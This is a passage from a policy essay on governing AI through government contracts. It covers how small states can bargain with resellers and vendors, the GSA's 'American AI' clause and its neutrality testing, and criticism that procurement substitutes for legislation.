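Most small buyers contract with a reseller or integrator rather than the developer, and that company can promise only what its own supplier has promised it. Sheppard Mullin's *GSA’s New Proposed “American AI” Clause for Schedule Contracts* (2026) says the March draft of the clause could affect subcontractors and service providers as well as contractors. A federal contractor might persuade a developer to accept new terms for the sake of the American market, but a local reseller in a country of two million people probably could not.

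That reseller may still be able to do a lot. It can replace a document, tighten a filter, translate instructions or move the chatbot to a better model. A small ministry would do well to set performance standards for the finished application and let the reseller decide how to meet them. If the contract requires 90% of answers on carers' benefits to be right in both official languages, the reseller has a reason to switch models if the current one falls short, and no one has to persuade the developer to retrain the model.

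Governments can also buy together. Fifty ministries that each spent $2 million a year would match the yearly value of the Pentagon's award. This would still be a tiny share of a leading developer's sales, but the group could pay for one good set of tests, hire lawyers once and offer an integrator a contract worth competing for. The group loses bargaining power if its members can't agree on what to ask for and each insists on its own hosting rules, languages and privacy terms. It probably works best if it sticks to a few common terms, such as notice of model changes and the right to run automated tests.

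Open-weight models strengthen a buyer's threat to leave a vendor. A ministry that can run such a model on its own computers has an alternative that no vendor can withdraw, and it can decide how long to keep using the version it tested. In their July letter, Nvidia and more than 230 other companies say that open-weight models help users avoid being locked in to one provider, though many of the signatories have commercial reasons to promote them. But a ministry that runs its own model also takes over the vendor's work. If the model handles the country's second language badly, the ministry has to fix the fault itself or hire someone who can.

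A small state can also copy a larger one's terms. GSA's clause is public, and a vendor that already gives American agencies a testing interface may be able to offer it elsewhere with little extra work. Not everything will transfer, however. Anthropic supplied American security agencies with a separate version of its model, so a fix made for them might never reach a foreign customer. A small state might also get terms it didn't want, since a model adjusted to meet the US government's idea of neutrality may not seem neutral to people in Kenya, for example.

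### Contracts in place of laws

One argument for governing AI through purchasing is speed. GSA turned a first draft into binding terms in seven and a half months, without waiting for Congress. The terms apply to products that agencies use on the public, where a government's responsibility is clearest. GSA also took two rounds of comments into account, and the final clause is clearer and more practical than the first draft. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who had opposed the neutrality requirements, called the result a better balance.

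Critics doubt whether a purchasing agency should be making these decisions. GSA first proposed the clause as part of a catalogue update, with a short comment period that it later extended, and put the final version into effect ahead of formal rulemaking. Palantir argued that GSA lacks authority to make a government-wide rule. Palantir had a commercial interest in that argument, but people with no contract at stake also have reason for concern. A claimant who gets bad advice from a chatbot is not a party to the contract, generally can't enforce its testing terms, and may never learn that the agency had a right to test if the agency never uses it.

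The Anthropic dispute raises this concern more sharply. Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amodei and Michael traded emails and draft contract language about whether the military could use AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Thayer reasonably argues that a company should not have the final word on lawful military uses, but that does not mean an official should settle the question in a private negotiation. Congress could decide it in public, and its decision would bind every vendor and outlast the contract.

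Vague conditions make it easier to use purchasing for political ends. GSA dropped most of its neutrality language but kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a term it did not define. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but fears that officials could call any content they dislike ideological and refuse to work with the vendor. Anex-Ries also thinks officials still have some room to coerce vendors. Since GSA can now suspend a model at any time, a vendor would struggle to show that a suspension was political.

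GSA could reduce this risk by publishing the scores below which it will suspend a model, and by giving the vendor the test results, but not the questions, whenever it suspends one. Outsiders could then see whether GSA treated rival companies alike. Officials would lose some discretion, which may be why neither the drafts nor the final clause set such a threshold.
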